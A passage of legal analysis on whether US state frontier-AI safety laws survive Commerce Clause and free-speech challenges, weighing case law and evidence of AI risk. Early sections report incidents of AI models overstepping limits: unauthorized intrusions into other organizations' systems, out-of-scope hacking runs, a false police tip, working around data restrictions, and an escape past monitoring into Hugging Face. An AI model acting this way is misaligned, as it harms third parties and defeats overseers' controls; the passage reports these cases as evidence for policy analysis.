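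Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar events in four tests, where its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, which makes their behaviour look more like an honest error. However, when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. Anthropic also found that the models never tried to hide what they had done, never worked with other agents, and sometimes tried to stop the task.

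The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and in most of the others the model probably had no chance to attack anyone. A challenger who divided four by 481 million might therefore wrongly call the risk negligible.

A more useful number comes from a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), and those actions affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true rate for the same test probably lies between about 11% and 35%. American judges look favourably on a method with a known margin of error, and the institute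 has no product to sell. But it had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave at an ordinary company.

More ordinary tasks have also gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site while trying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Fortune reported that the site marked the tip as spam and the police never received it. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that the model gets around an obstacle when it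 should stop.

A false tip is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe, and Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the hacking incidents. They still help a state because they occurred outside hacking tests, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that its models exceed their instructions only when told to attack a computer.

### Warnings and risk estimates from developers

Amodei said at a public event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. The remark shows that a well-informed person with a financial interest in AI takes the danger seriously, and a legislature could rely on it under *Beach*. It would prove much less at trial, because Amodei did not say which outcomes he meant, when they might happen, or how he reached the number. The figure may include misuse and political upheaval as well as loss of control. A judge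 could exclude such a figure from an expert witness who gave no method for it, because *Joiner* allows courts to reject an opinion that rests only on the expert's own word.

Developers' formal assessments are more careful and less alarming. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. A challenger would certainly quote this. The report is consistent with Amodei's estimate, since he was talking about the future of AI and the report covered existing models. A state would have to be equally clear about whether its claim concerned existing models or future AI. SB 53 applies to each new model as developers build it, so California's interest does not depend on whether last year's models were dangerous.

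These assessments can also be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic missed this gap when it published a risk report in February 2026. The company later raised its rating of the risk for that period from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. It thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased the actual danger. The error concerned misuse rather than alignment, but it gives a state a reason not to rely entirely on developers' own assessments.

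A decision that costs a developer money is usually more convincing than a warning. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The decision shows that a leading developer considered alignment problems serious enough to delay a product, but not that the model would have hurt anyone. A judge could not assess the decision without seeing the tests, though a state could demand the results during a lawsuit and question the people who ran the tests. The challenger would point out that OpenAI held the model back voluntarily.

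The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts prepares for governments, is probably the best summary for a state to file. Its second edition, published in February 2026, found that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a catastrophic loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, and that experts disagreed about how likely such a loss was. An expert witness could rely on the report, and a judge might let the witness read parts of it aloud as an authoritative publication. Its account of the disagreement would help both sides. Because it was published before the incidents of summer 2026, the state would need a witness to explain what they add to its findings.

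Taken together, this evidence supports the claim that models sometimes defeat the controls their developers rely on, and that the developers do not fully understand when this will happen. That is more than conjecture and is comparable to finding parasites in Taylor's shipment. The evidence does not support any particular probability of mass death. A court that followed *Taylor* would not need such a probability to find a legitimate interest, but a court that required a significant risk, as in the benzene case, might find the evidence insufficient.

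### Whether disclosure would reduce the danger

The fourth premise may be the weakest in practice. Published plans and incident reports do not stop a model from escaping. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect, even though OpenAI had monitoring tools, published safety policies and a legal duty to follow them.

A law that fails once may still be useful. OpenAI's account suggests how better procedures could help. One of its teams had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Since the intrusion, the company has set clearer rules for who must respond to such warnings and who can stop a test. A statute that requires developers to write down such rules, and penalizes them for ignoring the rules, could plausibly help them catch the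 next warning earlier.

That possibility is enough under rational basis review. Under a stricter test, California would need evidence that SB 53 had changed what developers do. OpenAI's reforms are weak evidence of this because the company had strong reasons to make them after an embarrassing break-in, even without a statute. The state could look for safeguards that a developer adopted while preparing its framework, or for an incident that one company reported and another then avoided.

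## Weighing safety benefits against burdens on interstate commerce

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has not acted, courts can strike down a state law that serves a legitimate interest if it burdens interstate commerce too heavily. This comes close to requiring judges to do a cost-benefit analysis. A developer or the Justice Department's AI task force could use the doctrine to challenge SB 53, RAISE or SB 315.

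### Three limits on state laws

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, divide the doctrine into three rules. Both work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups, but their summary is a standard one:

- A state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states. Courts strike down nearly every law that openly does so, and Maine's baitfish ban was a rare exception.
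- A state may not regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders.
- A law that treats everyone alike still fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

The second rule has become much weaker. Challengers used to argue that a state law was almost automatically invalid if, in practice, it controlled commerce in other states. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the older decisions concerned laws on prices, such as a New York law that stopped out-of-state dairy farmers from undercutting local ones. He pointed out that many state laws, including taxes and environmental rules, affect behavior in other states.

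A state still cannot directly regulate a deal between outsiders that has no connection to the state. It also cannot prosecute an outsider for an act elsewhere that neither caused harm inside the state nor was meant to cause harm there.

### The cantaloupe case

The third rule comes from a dispute over where a farming company, Bruce Church, had to pack its cantaloupes. The company had spent more than $3 million turning desert near Parker, Arizona, into farmland, and the cantaloupes it grew there were unusually good. It sent them 31 miles to its packing sheds in Blythe, California, and sold them in boxes that did not mention Arizona. In 1968 an Arizona official ordered the company to pack the melons before they left the state. That required a new shed, which would have cost about $200,000 and could not be built in time to save a $700,000 crop.

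Justice Potter Stewart set out the test in the Supreme Court's *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc* (1970). A judge who applies it works through four steps:

1. Check that the law treats local and outside businesses alike and affects interstate commerce only incidentally. If it discriminates, a much stricter test applies.
2. Identify a legitimate local interest.
3. Ask whether the burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".
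4. In deciding how much burden to tolerate, consider what kind of interest is at stake and whether the state could protect it as well with less effect on other states.

The word "clearly" favours the state, since a law can survive even if its burdens somewhat exceed its benefits. "Putative" means supposed, which suggests that the state need not prove the benefits as firmly as a plaintiff proves an injury.

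Arizona still lost. Stewart assumed that the state had a legitimate interest in its growers' reputation, but called that interest "minimal at best". He cared more about the nature of the burden than its size, because courts particularly distrust laws that make a company do work inside a state when it could do the work more efficiently elsewhere. He never estimated how much Arizona's other growers would benefit from having the state's name on the box. He also distinguished the order from laws on safety, where courts had long accepted local regulation.

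### When judges disbelieve a safety benefit

States have nevertheless lost some safety cases, including one over an Illinois rule that required trucks to use curved mudguards. With two possible exceptions, the mudguards that other states required did not meet the Illinois standard, and Arkansas's rule directly conflicted with it. Installing a set cost $30 or more per vehicle, or between $4,500 and $45,840 for each of the trucking companies involved. Changing mudguards at the border could take two to four hours, and companies could not predict which trailers would enter Illinois, so they would have had to re-equip all of them. The new mudguards were no safer than ordinary ones and created some hazards of their own.

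In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state safety law and called the case exceptional. Under the test it applied, a safety law stands unless its overall effect on accidents is too "slight or problematical" to outweigh the national interest in free-moving commerce.

Iowa lost a similar case over a ban on 65-foot trucks with two trailers, which every other western and midwestern state allowed. The ban cost trucking companies about $12.6 million a year. At a 14-day trial, the company that sued presented 1978 figures from its own fleet. Its long trucks and its ordinary 55-foot trucks had each travelled 56 million miles on the same routes. The long trucks had 106 accidents with 17 injuries, the ordinary trucks had 100 accidents with 27 injuries, and each type had one fatal accident. Iowa could not produce a witness who thought the long trucks were more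 dangerous overall.

In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp* (1981), six Supreme Court justices voted against Iowa's ban on long trucks, for two different reasons. Justice Powell, writing for four of them, weighed the evidence and found the safety benefit "illusory". He also saw signs that Iowa wanted to push traffic onto its neighbours. Cities on the state border could admit the long trucks, and the governor had vetoed a bill to allow them statewide, partly because it would help out-of-state companies. Iowa's transport director admitted that the ban caused more accidents nationally but said the state's primary concern was Iowa.

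Justice Brennan, joined by Marshall, thought this purpose alone made the ban unconstitutional. He would not have judged the accident evidence himself. He wrote that if a safety benefit is real, courts must let lawmakers decide how much it is worth. Justice Rehnquist and two other dissenters agreed on that point, and Rehnquist remarked that this made a majority of five. Their agreement is not binding, because it combines a concurrence with a dissent, but it would be useful to a state defending a frontier safety law.

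A challenger to SB 53 would probably call its benefit illusory too. The word fits Iowa's ban better, because the judges in that case had good evidence, from 112 million miles of driving, that shorter trucks were no safer. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so a court could say that California has not measured the benefit, but not that there is none. That difference might not matter to a judge who followed Powell, because Powell also faulted Iowa for failing to produce persuasive evidence. A judge who followed Brennan would ask only whether California's lawmakers could rationally have expected the law to help.

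### Milk containers and debatable evidence

Two months before *Kassel*, the Court had been much more generous to Minnesota. The state had banned the sale of milk in throwaway plastic containers but allowed paperboard cartons. Opponents presented impressive evidence that shoppers would switch to cartons, which they said used more energy and took up more space in landfills. A trial judge found the evidence "in sharp conflict" and ruled against the state. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed and called one of the claimed benefits "speculative and illusory".

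The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co* (1981). Justice Brennan wrote that a state does not have to convince a court that its lawmakers were right. The challengers lose if the question is "at least debatable" on the evidence the legislature had. Minnesota's legislators had also wanted to act before dairies invested heavily in plastic packaging and became resistant to change, and Brennan accepted that as a reason for not waiting. A state could defend an early AI law in the same way.

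Most of this reasoning concerned an equal protection claim, where rational basis review applied. The Court considered the commerce claim separately under *Pike* and found no excessive burden, partly because it had no reason to think local firms would gain at the expense of out-of-state firms. Brennan later relied on *Clover Leaf* in his *Kassel* opinion, so he evidently thought lawmakers deserved similar deference in commerce cases. Powell's opinion in *Kassel* shows that not every justice agreed.

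### Counting the votes in the pork case

*Ross* is the Supreme Court's most recent major decision on *Pike* balancing, and the justices disagreed about nearly everything except how to resolve the claim about out-of-state effects. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork. Producers estimated that the law would raise farm production costs by 9.2% and require $290 million to $348 million of new investment. The trial judge dismissed their suit before hearing evidence, so the Supreme Court assumed their factual claims were true and considered whether they were enough to support a lawsuit.

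| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a law almost automatically invalid if it controls commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Can judges weigh economic costs against benefits of this kind? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the producers allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
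| Should the producers' *Pike* claim continue? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett |

Six justices agreed with the producers that judges can do the weighing, and five agreed that the burden was substantial. The producers lost because only four justices agreed with them on both points.

Gorsuch thought that no legal rule could tell a judge how to compare money with voters' moral objection to cruelty. He quoted Scalia's remark in *Bendix Autolite v. Midwesco* (1988) that this kind of balancing is like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Roberts replied that courts often have to weigh unlike things. In free speech cases, for example, they have weighed clean streets against the right to hand out leaflets. Sotomayor agreed with Roberts that judges can do this, though she urged caution.

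The justices also disagreed about what lower courts should take from the decision. Kavanaugh wrote that the finding of no substantial burden controls, and that six justices had kept the *Pike* test. Gorsuch replied that the result depended equally on his view that the values could not be compared. When no single explanation has a majority, lower courts usually follow the narrowest one that supports the result. Sotomayor described her ground, the lack of a substantial burden, as much narrower. A developer challenging an AI law will therefore probably have to allege a substantial burden before a court considers the law's benefits.

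If the case gets that far, AI safety should be easier to compare with money than animal welfare is. Government agencies already put a dollar value on preventing a death, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by a dollar amount, $1 billion in property damage. Barrett objected to weighing moral judgments against "dollars and cents", so she might be willing to weigh deaths and property damage. That would address Scalia's objection that the two sides can't be compared, but the judge still wouldn't know how likely the deaths and damage are.

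### Which costs count

The four justices who found no substantial burden in the pork case did not count any higher price Californians pay for pork because of a law they voted for, or sales that one out-of-state company loses to another. The Court had already ruled that such lost sales do not count in a 1978 case about a Maryland law that barred oil producers from running petrol stations. The four justices also reasoned that the Constitution does not protect a company's favourite way of doing business. The producers had admitted that 28% of the industry already used some form of group housing for sows, so Gorsuch thought others might change their methods and take over the California market.

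Roberts distinguished the direct cost of obeying a law from wider harm to a market, such as the delays an Illinois law caused for trucks, and he would have counted the wider harm too. He accepted the claim that farmers would have to follow California's rules even if they did not want to sell there, because packers divide each pig and sell the parts in many states.

An AI developer could similarly argue that customers in all 50 states would share the cost of compliance, because it sells access to the same model everywhere. But the comparison with pork is imperfect, because Proposition 12 forces farmers to produce meat differently, while SB 53 mostly requires documents about a model that the developer would have built anyway.

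No measured cost of complying with SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 seems to be public. Even Ramaswamy and Perault, who argue that state laws may overburden start-ups, give no estimate. For illustration, a developer that assigned 20 people to the three laws at $500,000 each would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

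A court should count only the costs that the challenged law adds. The major developers published safety frameworks before SB 53, and the EU's AI Act requires similar assessments and reports, so attributing the cost of a developer's whole safety department to SB 53 would greatly overstate its burden. Counting only added costs can also understate the burden, since each of three overlapping laws may appear to add little cost if an analyst assumes that the other two already exist.

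Challengers will probably also forecast lost innovation, because the sums are much larger. Suppose a developer claims that SB 53 will cost the economy $10 billion in products that never appear. The forecast might depend on four steps: the paperwork delays a model, the delay is long enough to matter, no competitor fills the gap, and the product would have succeeded. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the expected loss is $625 million, which is still far more than any likely compliance cost. But that estimate depends entirely on guesses about the four steps.

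In the pork case, Gorsuch wrote that plaintiffs must allege facts that make a substantial harm to commerce plausible, and that a merely "speculative" possibility is not enough. A state can cite this standard against vague predictions that its law will hurt innovation. But Roberts would count economic harms even when they are hard to quantify and may not arise immediately. A judge who counts such harms should be equally willing to count safety benefits that are hard to quantify.

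### Proposals for better evidence

Ramaswamy and Perault argue that *Pike* requires a cost-benefit analysis but gives judges neither the data nor a method. They ask, for example, whether $3 of cost for every $1 of benefit would be "clearly excessive", or whether it would take $4. Their solution is to have governments collect the evidence before a case begins:

- Legislators would publish a statement with each AI law, estimating its costs, describing the harm and the expected reduction in it, and explaining why they rejected milder options.
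- A government office would check every six to twelve months whether the predicted costs and benefits had appeared.
- Companies could report their compliance costs voluntarily, including through an anonymous federal website.
- The White House office that Sunstein once ran would analyse state laws that the Attorney General or Commerce Secretary considered too burdensome.
- States would audit the benefits of their own AI laws and the costs that other states' laws impose on them.
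- Pilot programmes would test a rule on a small scale before a legislature made it permanent.
- Federal and state lawyers would put this evidence before courts, and judges would get training and expert help in using it.

Some of these ideas would improve any law. A record of the alternatives that legislators considered would help a judge with the fourth step of *Pike*, and the authors reasonably say it could also help a good law survive. Several of the other ideas favour challengers. If federal officials choose laws to analyse because they already think them too costly, the results will not be a fair sample. Companies that report costs anonymously have a reason to exaggerate, and their figures would be hard to check.

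The proposals also suit frequent harms much better than rare ones. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 and a safety law would halve it. The chance of two years passing without a disaster would be about 99.8% without the law and 99.9% with it. A two-year pilot would therefore reveal the law's costs but almost certainly no benefit. A fair review would have to use indirect evidence, such as whether developers found dangerous behaviour earlier, fixed more of the problems they found, or followed their own frameworks more closely.

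Gorsuch's opinion in the pork case provides another reply to Ramaswamy and Perault. He objected that judges have no rule for comparing different kinds of value, and better data would not supply one. He suggested that producers who wanted a single national standard should ask Congress, which can gather evidence and is accountable to voters. AI developers can do the same, although Congress has so far been slow to agree on a law.

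*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, disputes how large the burden is. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on sexual material online because websites could not then tell New Yorkers from anyone else, so complying meant changing a site for the whole country. The essay argues that companies can now locate users and adjust their services state by state. It cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites and acknowledged how much the internet had changed.

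This argument works well for a law about what a chatbot may show children in one state. It works less well for frontier safety laws, because a developer can switch off a feature in Illinois but cannot train a model safely for Illinois alone, and a stolen model is dangerous everywhere. The Harvard Law Review essay is more convincing when it argues that challengers need evidence of a specific burden and cannot win just by showing that state laws differ.

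### Applying the test to the three statutes

None of the three laws openly favours local companies, since their thresholds depend on computing power and revenue. Courts defer to state safety laws partly because local businesses usually share the burden and can complain to their own legislators, as Powell explained in *Kassel*. California's law does burden local businesses, but New York's and Illinois's laws regulate mostly outsiders, so a court might examine them more closely. But a heavy burden on outsiders does not prove discrimination, since Maryland won its petrol station case even though it had no oil producers of its own.

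A court can usually strike down one provision and leave the rest, so each duty needs its own assessment.

**Frameworks and transparency reports.** A developer can probably write one framework that satisfies all three states, whereas one set of mudguards could not satisfy both Illinois and Arkansas. If the framework commits the developer to holding back a dangerous model, the delay could be expensive, but the developer chose that commitment. OpenAI's July incident showed why the benefit is uncertain. Since the burden is small, these duties should survive unless the states begin to require contradictory contents.

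Incident reporting requirements are probably the easiest to defend. A developer that reports within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, also meets California's 15-day deadline. The reports warn officials about real events and could help other developers avoid repeating them. A challenger might argue that one report to a single office would work as well, and a state could respond by accepting a copy of what the developer has already filed elsewhere.

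SB 53's requirement that companies regularly summarize risks from internal use of their models costs little, but it reaches further beyond California than the law's other requirements. It could apply to a company that trains and uses a model only in Texas and never offers it to Californians. California could argue that an escaped model would threaten its residents wherever the escape began. The company would answer that California is supervising work in another state because of a harm that may never occur. *Ross* did not settle that dispute, because Proposition 12 applied only to pork sold in California. The Ninth Circuit's approval of reports from out-of-state fuel producers also helps less here, because that case concerned fuel sold in California.

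Only Illinois requires outside audits, which are probably the most expensive duty in the three laws. They also have a clearer connection to safety than self-reporting, because the auditor checks whether the developer does what it promised. The requirement would be hard to defend if Illinois insisted on Illinois auditors, since that would resemble Arizona's demand for a local packing shed. A challenger could also propose that the state accept an audit done for another government. The duty does not begin until 2028, so a developer that sued in early 2027 would have to rely on predicted costs, which Illinois could call speculative.

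New York and Illinois ban developers from developing or operating frontier models unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The size of the fee would matter more than the filing, and a fee that grew well beyond the cost of supervision would be easier to challenge.

California and Illinois would have little difficulty defending whistleblower protections. States have long regulated how employers treat their workers, and a rule against punishing employees who report danger hardly affects trade between states.

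### Counting only in-state losses

*Pike* refers to local benefits, and the Court held in *MITE* that a state has no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who live elsewhere. A strict judge might therefore ignore lives saved in other states. The break-even calculation can show how much this would matter. For the hypothetical law that costs $50 million a year, the required cut in the yearly probability of a disaster becomes

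cost that counts ÷ (state's share of the loss × total loss)

The table assumes a $1 trillion disaster whose damage spreads evenly across the American population.

| Losses that count | Required cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.005 percentage points (1 in 20,000) |
| California, about 12% | about 0.04 points (1 in 2,400) |
| New York, about 6% | about 0.08 points (1 in 1,200) |
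| Illinois, about 4% | about 0.13 points (1 in 800) |

Illinois would have to show three times as large an effect as California for an identical law, which is odd in a system that treats states as equals. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, Justice Gorsuch rejected the idea that California should have less power to regulate because its market is so large. It would be just as strange to give Illinois less power because its population is small.

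The table also overstates the cut required of a state, because it counts only the benefits within that state but all of the costs. The relevant burden under *Pike* is the one on interstate commerce. If a court counted only a fifth of the $50 million, because the rest fell on Californians, the required cut for California would fall to about 0.008 points. If "clearly excessive" meant that the burden had to be at least twice the benefit, the required cut would halve to about 0.004 points, slightly below the figure for the whole country. But a court might count more than a fifth, since a Californian developer's sales to other states are also interstate commerce.

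The figures show how much a ruling could depend on legal choices about what to count, even if both sides agreed on the science. A judge is unlikely to write out this calculation, and Stewart, who devised the test, did not attempt anything like it.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

The first prominent test of these arguments against a state AI law ended, at least for a time, without a decision on them. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The act addresses algorithmic discrimination, such as an AI system treating job applicants differently because of their race or sex, rather than frontier safety.

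xAI complained about both the law's reach and its burden on commerce. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports its argument that the act applies to any AI system that affects even one Colorado resident. The company also said it would have to redesign, retrain or constrain its Grok model. It could quote Colorado's own leaders in support, because the governor and attorney general had both expressed doubts about a "state-by-state patchwork" of rules.

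The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Colorado's was the only state AI law Trump's executive order had singled out. But the department relied on equal protection rather than interstate commerce. It argued that developers could prevent unequal outcomes only by considering race, sex and religion, which would itself be discrimination, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

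Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of the act, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Both sides had asked for the pause. According to HR Dive, xAI was to renew its challenge within 28 days after Colorado adopted new rules or a new statute. State lawmakers then advanced a narrower bill focused on transparency, which was awaiting the governor's decision when Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* described it. The judge had not ruled on the commerce claim when enforcement stopped, and no later ruling on it had been widely reported by early December 2026.

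Even a full decision would have been an imperfect guide to SB 53. Colorado would have found it easier than California to show a benefit, because it could point to discrimination against its own residents, a local harm with a long record. xAI's claimed burden was also heavier, since retraining a model costs far more than reporting on one. If the company sues over a revised law, the judge may not need to decide the commerce claim, because xAI also made a free speech claim, on which the burden of proof may favour it.

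## Free speech limits on mandatory safety disclosures

A free speech claim like xAI's could threaten SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 more than a Commerce Clause claim would, because the three laws mostly require developers to publish or report information. Under the First Amendment, a government that tells a company what to say is regulating its speech and usually needs evidence to justify doing so. A developer could therefore win on free speech grounds even if its compliance costs were far too small to win under *Pike*.

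### Three standards of review

The evidence a state needs depends on which of three standards the judge applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. By default, courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate the content of speech, and few laws survive it. They apply two milder standards to commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement.

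The intermediate standard comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements promoting electricity use. The mildest comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that.

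| Standard | Speech it covers | What the state must show about the harm | What it must show about the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | It is potentially real, not purely hypothetical | It is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | It is real | It reduces the harm materially and fits the purpose reasonably well |
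| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | It is an actual problem that the state has a compelling interest in solving | No alternative that interferes less with speech would work |

A judge who thinks loss of control over AI is possible but unproven could uphold a disclosure duty under *Zauderer* but strike it down under strict scrutiny.

It is unclear whether a safety report counts as commercial speech. A developer's assessment of whether its model could escape is not an advertisement, and most of the people the report might protect are not the developer's customers. If a judge decides that the report is not commercial speech, the state will probably lose.

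### When judges rejected a predicted harm

In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Florida could not stop Scott Fane, an accountant, from phoning potential business clients uninvited. Florida's Board of Accountancy had banned such calls because it feared that accountants who solicited work would lose their independence and overlook clients' misconduct. Justice Kennedy wrote that "mere speculation or conjecture" cannot justify a restriction on commercial speech. The Board had no studies and not even an anecdote about a Florida accountant. Its main evidence was an affidavit from a former chairman that repeated the Board's fears.

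*Edenfield* requires some evidence, but not much. Two years after that decision, Florida used surveys and complaints from the public to successfully defend a 30-day ban on lawyers writing to accident victims.

The Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to children in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants* (2011), so the state needed much stronger evidence. California cited psychological studies that linked such games to aggression. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the studies showed a correlation with tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes afterward. One of the researchers had found similar effects from cartoons. Scalia wrote that the state bore "the risk of uncertainty", so ambiguous proof was not enough. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that judges should defer to legislators when experts disagree about a danger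 to children.

A state can also lose under the mildest standard if it has no evidence. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court considered California's rules for centres that try to persuade pregnant women not to have abortions. Centres without a medical licence had to say so in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. The Court ruled against the state by five votes to four. It found the justification for this notice purely hypothetical, because California had no evidence that women didn't already know the centres were unlicensed. The Court also said it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted, and defenders of an AI safety law would quote that passage.

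### When a prediction was enough

A 1992 federal statute required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. Congress predicted that the companies would otherwise drop many stations and that some of those stations would then fail, leaving fewer free channels for the 40% of households without cable. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court held that judges owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, since lawmakers must often act without complete data. But the Court also required Congress to draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and it sent the case back for more evidence.

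After 18 months of further fact-finding, the Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four. The majority asked whether Congress's forecast was reasonable, not whether it was correct. The new evidence also showed a modest burden, since about 94.5% of cable systems did not have to drop any programmes.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court required less proof for a much heavier restriction. An American human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the government lists as a terrorist organization, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. Federal law made such training a crime. The Court upheld this application of the law six to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the training might free resources for violence and make the organization seem more legitimate. He accepted that conclusions about national security often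 rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". Justice Breyer dissented, partly because the government had not shown that teaching people to petition the United Nations would help them commit violence.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a harm that had not happened. Congress had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the market, partly because China might obtain data on the app's 170 million American users. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to do this and had better ways to spy. The justices unanimously upheld the law, holding that Congress could reasonably infer from substantial evidence that China might use ByteDance to get the data, even if it had never done so.

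### Why the outcomes differ

National security explains the Court's deference to the government in *Humanitarian Law Project* and probably helped the government in *TikTok*, but *Turner* was about local television. States can claim little of this national security deference, because Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Humanitarian Law Project* relied on the special knowledge and responsibilities of Congress and the president in foreign affairs, which California's legislature lacks. If federal agencies concluded that frontier models threatened national security, California could use their findings as evidence, but it would still have to defend its own law.

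The kind of speech matters more. California relied on *Turner* in the video game case, and Scalia answered that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that did not depend on what anyone said. SB 53 tells developers what to write about, so a state can't assume *Turner* applies. But the level of scrutiny doesn't fully explain the outcomes, since the Court applied intermediate scrutiny in both *Edenfield* and *Turner* and reached opposite results.

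That difference comes from the evidence, since Florida's accountancy board had almost none and Congress had held years of hearings. But even extensive research does not help if it measures the wrong thing, as California's studies did when they measured how much noise children made. A state could lose for the same reason if it offers the July intrusion into Hugging Face as proof that a later model could kill thousands of people.

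Under intermediate scrutiny, the state has a fairly good case that the danger is real. The incidents of 2026 give it far more evidence than Florida had, and under *TikTok*, a government may act before the feared event has occurred. The state would have more trouble showing that its law reduces the danger to a material degree.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The most advanced speech case about AI disclosure concerns another California statute, AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

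xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, and that the statute was too vague. The company's claim about trade secrets looks weak. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general summaries without apparent difficulty, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. SB 53 is less exposed to that claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

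On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. He thought the training-data summaries it requires were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare the models on sale. xAI had argued that the law's real aim was to root out bias in training data, which would make it politically controversial. Bernal found that this aim came from a supporter's testimony, not the statute. He chose intermediate scrutiny over the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising.

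Judge Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win its challenge to California's training data disclosure law, partly because of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He thought it was too early to say whether California had required more disclosure than it needed.

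In its opening brief on appeal, summarized in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argued that "consumer curiosity" does not justify compelled speech and that Judge Bernal had himself merely speculated that California might find a better reason later. The second point has some force. If California must prove at trial that its law fits its purpose, under *O Centro* it bears the same burden at the preliminary stage, so doubt about the fit should favour xAI.

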